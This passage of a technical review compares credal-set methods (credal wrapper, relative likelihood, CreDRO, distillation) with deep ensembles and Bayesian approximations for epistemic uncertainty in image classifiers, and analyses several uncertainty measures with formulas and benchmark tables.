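The shared baseline allows a direct comparison of the two credal methods. With ResNet50, credal deep ensembles lead on CIFAR10 against SVHN (96.55 to 93.77) and on CIFAR100 against Tiny-ImageNet (82.54 to 81.00). The wrapper leads on the other two pairs (88.78 to 88.10 and 80.22 to 78.55). Special training therefore brought no consistent benefit over wrapping existing networks. Credal deep ensembles are far ahead with ViT, but they trained for longer in that comparison.

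### Choosing members by likelihood

Credal relative likelihood addresses a different weakness of ordinary ensembles. Networks trained to completion tend to cluster around the best-fitting one, so their disagreement represents only a small part of the range of plausible networks. Löhr and colleagues cover more of that range by controlling how each network is initialised and when its training stops.

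Löhr and colleagues first train a reference network as well as they can, then measure each member's likelihood relative to it. Members stop training at evenly spaced targets. For five members and an α of 0.8, the published algorithm gives targets of 0.80, 0.84, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.96. At the start, a constant of 100 pushes each member towards its own class. They show that without this constant, every member begins by giving all classes nearly equal probability. The credal set therefore starts out tiny, which wrongly indicates little epistemic uncertainty, and grows during training.

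They tested detection with ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR10, averaged the results over three runs, and scored every method by the entropy difference. Places is a collection of scene photographs.

| Method | SVHN | Places | CIFAR100 | FMNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 95.7 ± 0.3 | 91.6 ± 0.1 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 95.2 ± 0.0 | 89.0 ± 0.1 |
| Credal ensembling | 95.5 ± 0.1 | 91.3 ± 0.0 | 91.4 ± 0.1 | 94.9 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.0 |
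| Credal deep ensemble | 94.3 ± 0.3 | 91.8 ± 0.0 | 91.2 ± 0.0 | 95.1 ± 0.2 | 88.4 ± 0.1 |
| Imprecise Bayesian network | 90.7 ± 0.6 | 88.5 ± 0.2 | 88.0 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 85.9 ± 0.2 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 94.8 ± 0.3 | 91.8 ± 0.2 | 91.6 ± 0.1 | 95.7 ± 0.2 | 88.9 ± 0.2 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 90.6 ± 0.8 | 89.4 ± 0.1 | 88.4 ± 0.3 | 93.6 ± 0.9 | 86.5 ± 0.2 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.4 | 73.9 ± 2.9 | 82.1 ± 0.7 | 79.6 ± 0.7 | 81.5 ± 2.0 | 78.8 ± 1.0 |
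| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 58.2 ± 4.1 | 73.6 ± 1.0 | 70.0 ± 1.3 | 67.6 ± 4.6 | 69.8 ± 1.3 |

The table compares only credal methods, so it doesn't show how they compare with a plain deep ensemble. Löhr and colleagues leave out Bayesian methods because their main criteria, coverage and efficiency, aren't well defined for Bayesian methods. That is a fair reason to exclude them from those two measures, but not from AUROC, which needs only a ranking of the inputs.

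The table shows little difference among the better credal methods. Relative likelihood with α = 1 beats the wrapper by half a point on clothing images and trails it by 0.9 points on house numbers. On the other three datasets, the two differ by at most 0.2 points. The elaborate training gains almost nothing over taking the smallest and largest probabilities from ordinary networks.

Lowering α steadily worsens detection, down to 58.2 on SVHN, which is not far above guessing. A low threshold admits poorly fitting members, whose predictions differ on familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones. The setting that makes the set most likely to contain the true distribution is therefore the worst for detection, and users have to decide which matters more.

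The wrapper's scores vary widely between laboratories. With ResNet18 on CIFAR10 against SVHN, it scores 95.7 in Löhr and colleagues' experiments and 88.63 in Wang and colleagues'. This seven-point gap is larger than any gain from wrapping in Wang and colleagues' results, and must come from different training and perhaps different ensemble sizes.

### Varying the pessimism of the members

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which introduces the most recent method, CreDRO, argues that if ensemble members differ only in their random starting weights, their disagreement mainly reflects chance in training. The argument applies to most earlier credal methods. Credal deep ensembles use a robust loss, but every member has the same δ, so their disagreement still comes mainly from the random starting weights. CreDRO gives each member a different δ, so that members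 also disagree because they make different assumptions about future data.

With M members and a lowest share of 0.5, the i-th member learns from the share

$$\delta_i = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{i-1}{M-1}$$

of each batch. For five members the shares are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1.

Training on the hardest images was a heuristic in the earlier work, but it has a firmer justification here. It is equivalent to training against an adversary who reweights the training images to make the network's average loss as high as possible, using weights that average 1 and never exceed 1/δ. The adversary maximises the loss by giving the maximum weight to the share δ of images with the highest losses and no weight to the rest. Training on the hardest half is therefore the same as training against an adversary who may double the weight of any image. Selecting within each batch only approximates this, because the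 hardest images in a batch are not always among the hardest in the whole dataset.

Using ordinary networks as members avoids the extra outputs of credal deep ensembles. It also allows training on labels that are distributions, such as the votes of several annotators, whereas the loss for credal deep ensembles requires a single correct class.

The CreDRO paper reports that its method consistently beats both earlier credal methods and the deep ensemble baseline across several detection benchmarks. It concludes that robust training yields much better estimates of epistemic uncertainty than random initialization does. The robust-loss control in the credal-deep-ensemble experiments does not support so broad a conclusion. In that control, ordinary networks were all trained on the hardest half of each batch, and detection scored by mutual information mostly got worse. If CreDRO's advantage comes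 from training, the variation in δ between members is the more likely cause, since applying the same robust loss to every member did not help.

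## The case for deep ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Nearly every credal method described so far needs several trained networks. Anyone who can train those networks can also run a plain deep ensemble, which is simpler, usually needs no more compute and has been tested for nine years. To justify its use, a credal set therefore has to add something to what the networks already provide.

### How ensembles became the standard

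Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues compared the main methods on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, MC dropout generally did worse than deep ensembles in that comparison, especially on out-of-distribution inputs. In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues extended this kind of test to a wider range of Bayesian methods in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*.

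Fort and colleagues offered an explanation in 2020 that treats the training loss as a landscape over all possible weights, with valleys where a network fits the training data well. Networks that start from different random weights end up in different valleys with high ridges between them. Their predictions can match on the training images and still differ on others. Variational inference and MC dropout draw all their samples from around one valley, so they miss these differences and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

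Results from SWAG support the explanation. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that a single training run visits near its end, so it also covers one valley, and it detects unfamiliar inputs poorly. MultiSWAG repeats the procedure for several independently trained networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that it closes much of the gap to deep ensembles. Wilson and Izmailov, who proposed MultiSWAG, conclude that a deep ensemble is a rough Bayesian average over several valleys.

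Deep ensembles have continued to perform well since then. Hofman and colleagues recommend them to practitioners who need one method for several tasks, because they were "consistently amongst the best-performing methods" in their benchmark. One of those tasks was active learning, in which a program chooses the images that people should label next. The experiment started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR10 images and added 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. When each method used its epistemic uncertainty to choose the images, accuracy averaged over the rounds was 84.3% for the deep ensemble, 83.9% for credal ensembling and 83.7% for the credal wrapper.

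A single network reached 81.5% by choosing the images on which its two highest probabilities were closest. Ensembles matched that figure even when they chose images at random, so most of their advantage came from being better classifiers. The advantage disappeared on a synthetic tabular dataset, where the single network scored 89.0%, the wrapper 83.7% and the deep ensemble 78.3%. The wrapper and the ensemble both scored about 86% when they chose by total uncertainty.

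Gillis and Trappenberg cite two earlier studies that urge caution about ensembles. Abe and colleagues (2022) found that other methods can provide much of an ensemble's benefit with less computation. Ashukha and colleagues (2020) found that common tests on familiar data overstate the benefit unless every method is first calibrated in the same way. Averaging overconfident predictions makes them less extreme, but temperature scaling can do the same for a single network by dividing its scores by a constant fitted on held-out data.

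### Whether the members differ enough

Ten networks that make the same predictions are no more informative than one. This redundancy is worst in variants that need less computation because their members share weights. BatchEnsemble, for example, keeps one set of weights and gives each member a small multiplicative adjustment. Zamyatin and colleagues (2026), whose work Gillis and Trappenberg review, found that its members made nearly identical predictions, because the shared weights dominate training.

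The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues includes a more extreme case, a sub-ensemble with ten final layers trained on top of one shared network. On CIFAR10, its epistemic uncertainty detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while ten separate networks scored 0.90 on near and 0.93 on far out-of-distribution images.

Separate networks can also be too similar. Kirsch (2025) argues that large models may share weights implicitly, so that an ensemble behaves like far fewer models. Fine-tuning is another likely cause of similarity. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started all ten members from the same pretrained weights, and they differed only through the randomness of the training steps. If the valley explanation is right, the members may never leave the valley they started in.

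These doubts apply equally to a credal set made from the same members. Only methods that train members to differ, such as credal relative likelihood and CreDRO, address the problem, and a plain ensemble could also average members trained in those ways.

### What the intervals leave out

The most direct objection to the credal wrapper is that it discards information. Hofman and colleagues built theirs from the ten networks of their deep ensemble, with no further training. The wrapper reduces the ten predictions to an interval for each class, and the predictions cannot be recovered from those intervals. For ten classes, the ensemble supplies 90 independent numbers per image and the wrapper keeps 20. Any score computed from the intervals can also be computed from the predictions, so the best possible score from the predictions must be at least as good as the best possible score from the intervals.

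The objection is correct, but researchers don't use the best possible score. They use mutual information, which may make poor use of the list. The following invented example has ten members and two classes, cat and dog:

| Image | Members' probabilities for cat | Interval | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine at 0.99, one at 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
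| B | five at 0.99, five at 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| C | five at 0.95, five at 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

Images A and B have the same interval, so the entropy difference cannot distinguish one network disagreeing with the rest from an even split, though mutual information can. But the two measures rank A and C in opposite orders. If A is unfamiliar and C is familiar, the one network's disagreement is a valid sign of that unfamiliarity, and the credal score gives the right order. Mutual information gives the right order if A is familiar and the network disagrees only because it was badly trained.

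The wrapper's detection scores rose as members were added, which suggests that members disagreed more often on unfamiliar images.

Giving every member equal weight is also an assumption. How often random seeds lead to a given kind of network depends on the optimizer and the starting weights, whereas a proper Bayesian average would weight each network by how probable it is given the data. If training rarely finds the network that handles an odd image correctly, the ordinary average gives that network little weight only because it is rare. The wrapper avoids this assumption, but its result depends entirely on the most extreme member for each class.

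Credal ensembling loses less information than the wrapper because its convex hull keeps every member that is not a mixture of the others. With ten members and 1,000 classes, the hull normally keeps all ten and omits only their weights. The information argument does not apply to credal deep ensembles or credal relative likelihood, because their networks are trained differently and may contain information that an ordinary ensemble lacks.

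### Training runs, passes and entropies

Ensembles take a lot of compute to train. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, one network took about 3 GPU-hours on ImageNet and an ensemble-based method took about 25. On CIFAR10, the figures were 30 minutes and 5 hours. Returns diminish after about five members, according to Fort and colleagues, so many users could halve the training time.

The benchmark used these settings:

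| Method | Networks to train | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 |
| Credal wrapper | the ensemble's 10 | 10 |
| MC dropout | 1 | 100 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 1, with about twice the parameters | 100 |
| Imprecise Bayesian network | 10, each with about twice the parameters | 200 |

The imprecise Bayesian network needs by far the most computation. Ten Bayesian versions of ResNet50 have about 512 million parameters and need 20 times as many passes per image as a deep ensemble. In *CreINNs*, Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues (2024) say the imprecise Bayesian network is about as complex as an ensemble of Bayesian networks, which they consider a serious obstacle to wider use. They report that a single CreINN needs much less computation per prediction than a variational Bayesian network.

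MC dropout saves training time and memory because it needs only one training run and one stored network, and it works immediately on any network that already contains dropout layers. But prediction with 100 passes takes ten times as much computation as running a ten-member ensemble once. Using fewer passes and a lower dropout rate can ruin the uncertainty estimate. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) used ten passes and a dropout rate of 10%, and the resulting epistemic uncertainty separated CIFAR10 from house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.51.

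A last-layer Laplace approximation takes even less compute. It needs no retraining, and the body of the network runs only once per image. The last layer holds about two million of ResNet50's parameters. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the method covers only a single valley of the loss landscape and treats the features learned by the rest of the network as certain. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, the Laplace approximation still matched the deep ensemble at OOD detection on ImageNet, though not on CIFAR10, and its accuracy-rejection score on ImageNet was lower than a single network's.

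Credal methods also require more computation after the passes. Mutual information takes a few sums, but the entropy difference requires two searches through the credal set for every image. The program finds the largest entropy by making the probabilities as equal as the intervals allow. In the weather example from the first section, all three can be one third, which gives 1.58 bits. The smallest entropy lies at a corner of the set, where every probability but one is at an end of its interval. In the example, it is 1.16 bits, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The entropy difference is therefore 0.43 bits, compared with 0.35 bits of mutual information for the same forecasts.

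The number of possible corners grows quickly with the number of classes. The searches therefore take milliseconds on CIFAR10, but classes had to be merged in the credal-wrapper experiments on CIFAR100 and ImageNet.

The generalized Hartley measure scales far worse because K classes have 2^K subsets, or 1,024 for ten classes and about 10^30 for a hundred. Computing it exactly from its definition is infeasible for CIFAR100 and ImageNet.

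A user who already has an ensemble and a ten-class problem can thus add the wrapper with little extra computation, and the wrapper experiments suggest that they may need fewer networks. Both plain and credal ensembles still require more computation than a single network. For users who cannot run an ensemble, Hofman and colleagues recommend deep deterministic uncertainty, which trains one slightly modified network and measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

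### Distilling a credal ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. When the teacher is an ensemble, an ordinary student learns only the average prediction, which doesn't show how much the members disagree. Wang and colleagues designed a student that also learns the credal set.

Their teacher is an ensemble of five with a credal wrapper. For C classes the student has 2C + 1 outputs: C intersection probabilities, the C widths of the intervals, and the fraction β that the wrapper uses to place the intersection probability inside them. In the weather example the targets would be the probabilities 0.325, 0.2875 and 0.3875, the widths 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and a β of 0.375. The student's outputs, marked S, are enough to rebuild each interval:

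$$\underline{p}_k = p^*_{S,k} - \beta_S\,\Delta p_{S,k}, \qquad \overline{p}_k = p^*_{S,k} + (1-\beta_S)\,\Delta p_{S,k} .$$

For rain this gives 0.325 − 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.1 and 0.325 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.7, as it should. The program cuts off any value below 0 or above 1. The training loss for each image adds three errors:

$$-\sum_k p^*_k \log p^*_{S,k} \;+\; \sum_k (\Delta p_k - \Delta p_{S,k})^2 \;+\; (\beta - \beta_S)^2 .$$

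Trained networks are nearly certain about their own training images, which would leave almost no width to learn. So during training, Wang and colleagues divide the teacher's scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the predictions less extreme. Dividing by 1 (no change) or by 10 gave worse detection.

They distilled 15 students from 15 different teachers for each type of network, all on CIFAR10. The results, in percent, are averages:

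| Network | Model | Accuracy | ECE | SVHN AUROC, epistemic | SVHN AUROC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Ensemble of five | 93.52 | 1.46 | 89.99 | 91.53 |
| VGG16 | Credal student | 92.23 | 6.71 | 93.56 | 92.51 |
| VGG16 | Ordinary network | 91.79 | 6.39 | – | 89.44 |
| ResNet18 | Ensemble of five | 93.37 | 1.84 | 87.63 | 88.76 |
| ResNet18 | Credal student | 92.93 | 4.82 | 88.73 | 88.81 |
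| ResNet18 | Ordinary network | 92.03 | 5.88 | – | 87.60 |
| ResNet50 | Ensemble of five | 93.40 | 1.32 | 89.50 | 94.89 |
| ResNet50 | Credal student | 91.77 | 6.34 | 96.69 | 94.80 |
| ResNet50 | Ordinary network | 91.60 | 5.81 | – | 93.55 |

The student processes the CIFAR10 test set in 2.26 seconds, compared with about 11 for the five-member ensemble. It also detects house numbers better than its teacher when judged by epistemic uncertainty, by a clear margin with VGG16 and ResNet50. But the teacher's score is mutual information and the student's is the entropy difference. When both use total uncertainty, the gap is less than one point for every network. Wang and colleagues do not report the entropy difference for the wrapped teacher, so their results don't show whether the student improved on it or scored higher only because of the different formula.

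It is also unclear why the student's intervals should widen on images of house numbers, since the teacher supplied targets only for CIFAR10 images. Students taught by ensembles of 15, 25 or 30 networks did not detect unfamiliar images reliably better than students taught by ensembles of five, although the ensembles themselves kept improving with size.

The student loses most of the ensemble's gains in ordinary classification. With VGG16 and ResNet50, it is barely more accurate than an ordinary network and slightly worse calibrated, with an ECE more than four times its teacher's. ResNet18 students keep more of the accuracy, but their ECE is still more than twice the teacher's. Wang and colleagues list calibration as a goal for future work and add that ECE may not be a fair measure of a credal prediction.

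Distillation also makes training longer, because the ensemble has to be trained first. One pass through the training data took 130 seconds for each of the five teacher networks and 660 seconds for the student. At 100 passes each, training takes about 18 hours for the teacher and another 18 for the student on the same GPU. Distillation saves time at prediction, so it reduces total computing time only for a classifier that makes a great many predictions.

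The method is untested on problems with 100 or 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues expect difficulties there because the teacher gives most classes a probability near zero, and such small targets could make the width part of the loss unstable.

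## Whether the gain comes from the credal set or from the uncertainty measure

The credal-wrapper experiments changed both the representation and the uncertainty measure, and either change could have raised the detection scores. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compute several uncertainty measures for each representation from the same predictions.

### Measures for a collection

Suppose an ensemble has M members and the problem has K classes. Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability that member m gives to class k, and $\bar p_k$ the average of these probabilities over the members. Let $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$ be the Shannon entropy of a distribution in bits. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

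$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

If all members agree, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. Otherwise the score estimates how much the log loss would fall on average if someone found out which member was right.

Label-wise variance does the same for squared error, with $p(1-p)$ in place of the entropy terms:

$$\mathrm{LWV} = \sum_{k}\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}(1-p_{m,k}) = \sum_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{m,k}-\bar p_k)^2 .$$

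The right-hand side is the ordinary variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes.

The Wasserstein measure uses distances. It is the average distance from the members to whichever single distribution lies closest to them overall:

$$\mathrm{WD} = \min_{p^*}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lvert p_{m,k}-p^*_k\rvert .$$

Half the sum of absolute differences between two distributions is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. In the weather example from the first section, one of the closest distributions is the first forecast, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Half of its probability must move to reach either of the other two forecasts, so the score is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.33. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of sets and distributions, print the formula without dividing by M, which doesn't change the ranking of inputs as long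 as every input has the same number of members.

### Measures for a credal set

For a credal set Q, the entropy difference is the largest entropy in the set minus the smallest:

$$\mathrm{ED} = \max_{p\in Q} H(p) - \min_{p\in Q} H(p).$$

The generalized Hartley measure extends an older and simpler one. If all that anyone knows about an outcome is that it belongs to a group of n classes, the Hartley measure of that ignorance is log₂ n bits. A credal set usually contains more information than that, so the generalized version divides a total mass of 1 among groups of classes and averages the logarithms:

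$$\mathrm{GH} = \sum_{A} m(A)\log_2|A|, \qquad m(A) = \sum_{B\subseteq A}(-1)^{|A\setminus B|}\,\underline P(B).$$

Here $\underline P(B)$ is the lower probability of a group B, meaning the least probability that any distribution in the set gives to the group as a whole. For a set defined by intervals, with lower ends $\underline p_k$ and upper ends $\overline p_k$, it is

$$\underline P(B) = \max\Big(\sum_{k\in B}\underline p_k,\ \ 1-\sum_{k\notin B}\overline p_k\Big).$$

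The weather intervals were 0.1 to 0.7 for rain, 0.1 to 0.6 for sun and 0.2 to 0.7 for cloud. Rain alone has a mass of 0.1, sun alone 0.1 and cloud alone 0.2. Cloud never exceeds 0.7, so rain and sun together have at least 0.3. Their individual masses account for 0.2 of this, leaving 0.1 for "rain or sun". The same calculation gives 0.1 for "rain or cloud" and nothing for "sun or cloud". The remaining 0.4 goes to the group of all three. Each mass is multiplied by log₂ of the number of classes in its group. Single classes contribute nothing because log₂ 1 is zero, so the score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.58, or 0.83 bits.

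Maximum mean imprecision is the widest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes:

$$\mathrm{MMI} = \max_{A}\ \big[\overline P(A)-\underline P(A)\big], \qquad \overline P(A) = 1-\underline P(\text{all classes outside } A).$$

With only two classes, the generalized Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of the probability interval. In the weather example, the interval for rain is 0.6 wide, so both measures are 0.6.

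### A two-class example

Suppose two members classify photographs as cat or dog. For one photograph they give cat the probabilities 0.6 and 1.0, and for another 0.2 and 0.8. The six scores are as follows:

| Measure | Members at 0.6 and 1.0 | Members at 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Wasserstein measure | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Entropy difference | 0.97 | 0.28 |
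| Generalized Hartley | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.40 | 0.60 |

On one photograph, the two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so they predict different animals. On the other, they give it 0.6 and 1.0, so both predict a cat and differ only in confidence. Five of the measures are higher for the first photograph, but the entropy difference is more than three times as high for the second.

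This happens because, with two classes, entropy is 0 at probabilities of 0 and 1, rises steeply from both ends, and is nearly flat around its peak of 1 bit at 0.5. Across the interval from 0.6 to 1.0, entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0, a difference of 0.97. Across the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, it is 0.72 bits at both ends and 1 bit at the peak, a difference of only 0.28. The entropy difference therefore measures how much the distributions in the set differ in randomness, and two distributions that predict opposite classes with equal confidence are equally random.

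An interval's position can affect its uncertainty score more than its width does. The entropy difference is 0.03 bits for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.72 bits for the interval from 0.8 to 1.0, although both are 0.2 wide. Mutual information also depends on position, but less strongly, with values of 0.03 and 0.11 bits for two members at the ends of these intervals. It can still be higher for a narrower interval than for a wider one. Members at 0.5 and 1.0 give 0.31 bits, while members at 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.28.

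The entropy difference also reaches its maximum too early. Wang and colleagues point out that every set containing both complete certainty about one class and an even split across all classes gets the maximum score. With two classes, the probability interval from 0.5 to 1 scores 1 bit, the same as the interval from 0 to 1, which represents total ignorance.

Interval widths also grow with the size of the ensemble, because a new member can widen an interval but never narrow it. If the members' probabilities were normally distributed, the average distance between the smallest and largest would be 2.3 standard deviations with five members, 3.1 with ten and 3.9 with 25. Widths from ensembles of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

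### What a measure of epistemic uncertainty should do

Theorists had objected to the entropy difference before these experiments. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, compared Bayesian and credal approaches to ensembles. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reviewed the measures proposed for credal sets. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, repeat one of the review's main criticisms, that the entropy difference has no meaning except as a remainder. Researchers chose the largest entropy to represent total uncertainty and the smallest to represent aleatoric uncertainty, then assumed that the difference was epistemic.

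The usual alternative is to check each candidate measure against a list of properties that a good measure should have. For two classes, Hüllermeier and colleagues consider increasing uncertainty by widening an interval or by shifting it towards 0.5. Shifting makes the outcome more random without adding ignorance, so a purely epistemic measure should respond only to widening. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, therefore require that the score stay the same when a set moves without changing shape. The entropy difference fails this requirement badly, as the two intervals of width 0.2 show. It does satisfy another common requirement, that a set never scores lower than one it contains.

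For an interval from a to b, the 2022 review's preferred measures divide a total uncertainty of min(1 − a, b) into an aleatoric part of min(a, 1 − b) and an epistemic part of b − a. In the example, members at 0.6 and 1.0 have an aleatoric uncertainty of 0 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.4. Members at 0.2 and 0.8 have an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.2 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.6. These formulas work only for two classes, so they can't be applied to CIFAR10, which has ten.

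Volume is one way to extend width to more classes. With two classes it is the length of the interval, and Sale and colleagues prove that it has nearly all the properties on their list. But with three or more, it can approach zero while the set still contains very different distributions. Suppose two members give fox exactly 0.02 but disagree completely about cat and dog. Their credal set is a line segment inside the triangle of possible distributions, so its area is zero.

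Sale and colleagues also show that when there are many classes, small changes to a set's boundary can greatly change its volume. Stretching a set by 10% in every direction multiplies its volume by about 2.4 with ten classes and by about 12,500 with a hundred. They conclude that volume is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty beyond two classes.

One could defend the entropy difference on practical grounds. Networks are nearly certain about most familiar images, so a credal set that ranges from near certainty to near ignorance could be a good sign that an image is unfamiliar. Experiments are needed to show whether the entropy difference ranks images well despite breaking a theoretical rule.

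### Six measures on the same predictions

Kaizheng Wang and colleagues ran the most controlled experiment on this question. Wang also led the credal-wrapper work, so he is not a sceptic of credal sets. For every test image, the program stored the members' predictions and computed the three collection measures from them. It then built intervals from the same predictions and computed the three credal measures from those intervals. The average prediction determined the class in both cases, so accuracy could not differ.

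Wang and colleagues took predictions from six families of model: variational inference and MC dropout, with ten passes each; deep ensembles of five; and three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, with four members each. These three were BatchEnsemble; masked ensembles, which use fixed masks to control how much the members share; and packed ensembles, which run several small members side by side inside one network. All six families used ResNet18 for CIFAR10 and ResNet34 for the ship photographs and tissue images. The team trained each model ten times per dataset.

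They compared measures with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between two measures' scores in each of the ten runs, ranks the differences by size, and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. A measure gains one point for each significant win at the 5% level and loses one for each significant loss. Each measure is compared with two others in its own representation and five in total, so across six model families its net wins can reach 12 within the representation and 30 overall.

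The next table gives the average AUROC in percent over the six families, with the net wins against all five rivals in brackets. The networks in the first two columns were trained on CIFAR10, and those in the third on SeaShip photographs of six types of ship.

| Measure | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | SeaShip-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 76.57 (−25) | 86.39 (−11) | 86.94 (−6) |
| Label-wise variance | 76.94 (−21) | 84.66 (−30) | 86.55 (−15) |
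| Wasserstein measure | 81.74 (+18) | 87.31 (+10) | 88.22 (+19) |
| Entropy difference | 77.97 (−8) | 87.44 (+17) | 85.16 (−30) |
| Generalized Hartley | 83.03 (+30) | 88.01 (+27) | 88.56 (+29) |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 80.38 (+6) | 86.30 (−13) | 87.68 (+3) |

On SVHN, the choice of uncertainty measure matters about four times as much as the choice between a collection of predictions and a credal set. Replacing mutual information with the Wasserstein measure adds 5.2 points without a credal set. Replacing the entropy difference with the generalized Hartley measure adds 5.1 points to the credal score. The best credal measure scores only 1.3 points higher than the best collection measure.

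A researcher who chose one formula for each side could therefore report the credal set as either better or worse on SVHN. It wins by 6.5 points with generalized Hartley against mutual information, but loses by 3.8 with the entropy difference against the Wasserstein measure. The usual pairing, entropy difference against mutual information, gives it a lead of 1.4 points.

The results are more regular within each representation. Among the collection measures, the Wasserstein measure has the maximum of 12 net wins on all three datasets. Among the credal measures, the generalized Hartley measure has 12 net wins on SVHN and SeaShip-O and 9 on Fashion-MNIST. The entropy difference has −12 on SVHN and SeaShip-O but +3 on Fashion-MNIST.

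Wang and colleagues suggest that the Wasserstein measure does well because it directly captures how far apart the members are, and that the generalized Hartley measure does well because it uses more of the set's structure. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test them.

### How a gap can be small and still consistent

On SeaShip-O, the generalized Hartley measure leads the Wasserstein measure by 0.34 points, while the published spread for each is more than 7 points. Those spreads cover all 60 runs and mostly reflect differences between the six model families, so they have little bearing on whether one measure beats another within a family. Scored by the generalized Hartley measure, variational inference reached 75.2, deep ensembles 92.4 and packed ensembles 94.0. Replacing variational inference with a deep ensemble thus gained 17 points on this test, far more than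 any change of measure.

Within one family, the spreads are smaller but can still mislead. For deep ensembles on SVHN, the generalized Hartley measure scores 84.45 ± 0.73 and the Wasserstein measure 83.26 ± 0.82. The 1.19-point gap would not count as clear by the standard applied earlier to the wrapper, but that standard is too strict when both scores come from the same networks. If there were no real difference, the chance of a given measure leading in all ten runs, by any margin, would be 1 in 1,024. The generalized Hartley measure beat all five rivals significantly in every family on SVHN, which accounts for its total of 30.

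Net wins show how regularly one measure beats another but not by how much, so they should be read alongside the AUROC figures. Low totals are also weak evidence. Each dataset involves 180 one-sided tests, and even if all the measures were equally good, about nine would be significant at the 5% level by chance. These chance results could produce a net score of 3 but not one of 29.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and on SVHN. Together with the earlier results, this allows a direct comparison of the usual pairing with a pairing of the measures that did best overall. A positive number favours the credal set:

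| Familiar / unfamiliar | Entropy difference minus mutual information | Generalized Hartley minus Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 / SVHN | +1.40 | +1.29 |
| CIFAR10 / Fashion-MNIST | +1.05 | +0.70 |
| SeaShip / SeaShip-O | −1.78 | +0.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST / SVHN | +0.67 | +0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST / CIFAR10 | +2.32 | +0.47 |
| SVHN / Fashion-MNIST | −0.55 | +0.37 |
| SVHN / CIFAR10 | −1.12 | +0.37 |

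With the usual pairing, the credal set does better on four of these seven tests and the collection on three. The collection also does better on the test with damaged ship photographs, which makes it four each. In the right-hand column, the credal set leads on all eight tests, but never by more than 1.3 points.

The entropy difference ranks first among the six measures on only one test, Fashion-MNIST against CIFAR10. It scores 93.1 there, ahead of 91.7 for the generalized Hartley, and has 29 net wins. So the practical defence of the entropy difference holds in some cases, but nobody has shown how to recognise them in advance. On all the accuracy-rejection tests in the study, the entropy difference did worst of the six.

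The generalized Hartley measure's lead doesn't help on problems with hundreds of classes, where computing it is infeasible. The remaining credal measures, the entropy difference and maximum mean imprecision, both score below the Wasserstein measure on six of the eight detection tests. On the other two, which both involve Fashion-MNIST, the entropy difference scores higher than the Wasserstein measure. All these datasets have ten classes or fewer, so the order could change with more classes.

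Whether the generalized Hartley measure's lead comes from the credal set is also debatable, since any score computed from the intervals can also be computed from the list. With two classes, the generalized Hartley measure is the largest probability minus the smallest, and the Wasserstein measure is the average distance from the median. Both summarize the spread of the same numbers. The generalized Hartley formula is a good one and comes from credal set theory, but one can apply it to an ordinary ensemble without that theory.

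### Distance-based measures

The newest proposals replace entropy with distance on the credal side as well. (Another line of work, by Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, builds credal measures from proper scoring rules, which are loss functions that reward honest probabilities.) González-García and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. Distance can have several meanings here, and their main version uses the share of probability that would have to move:

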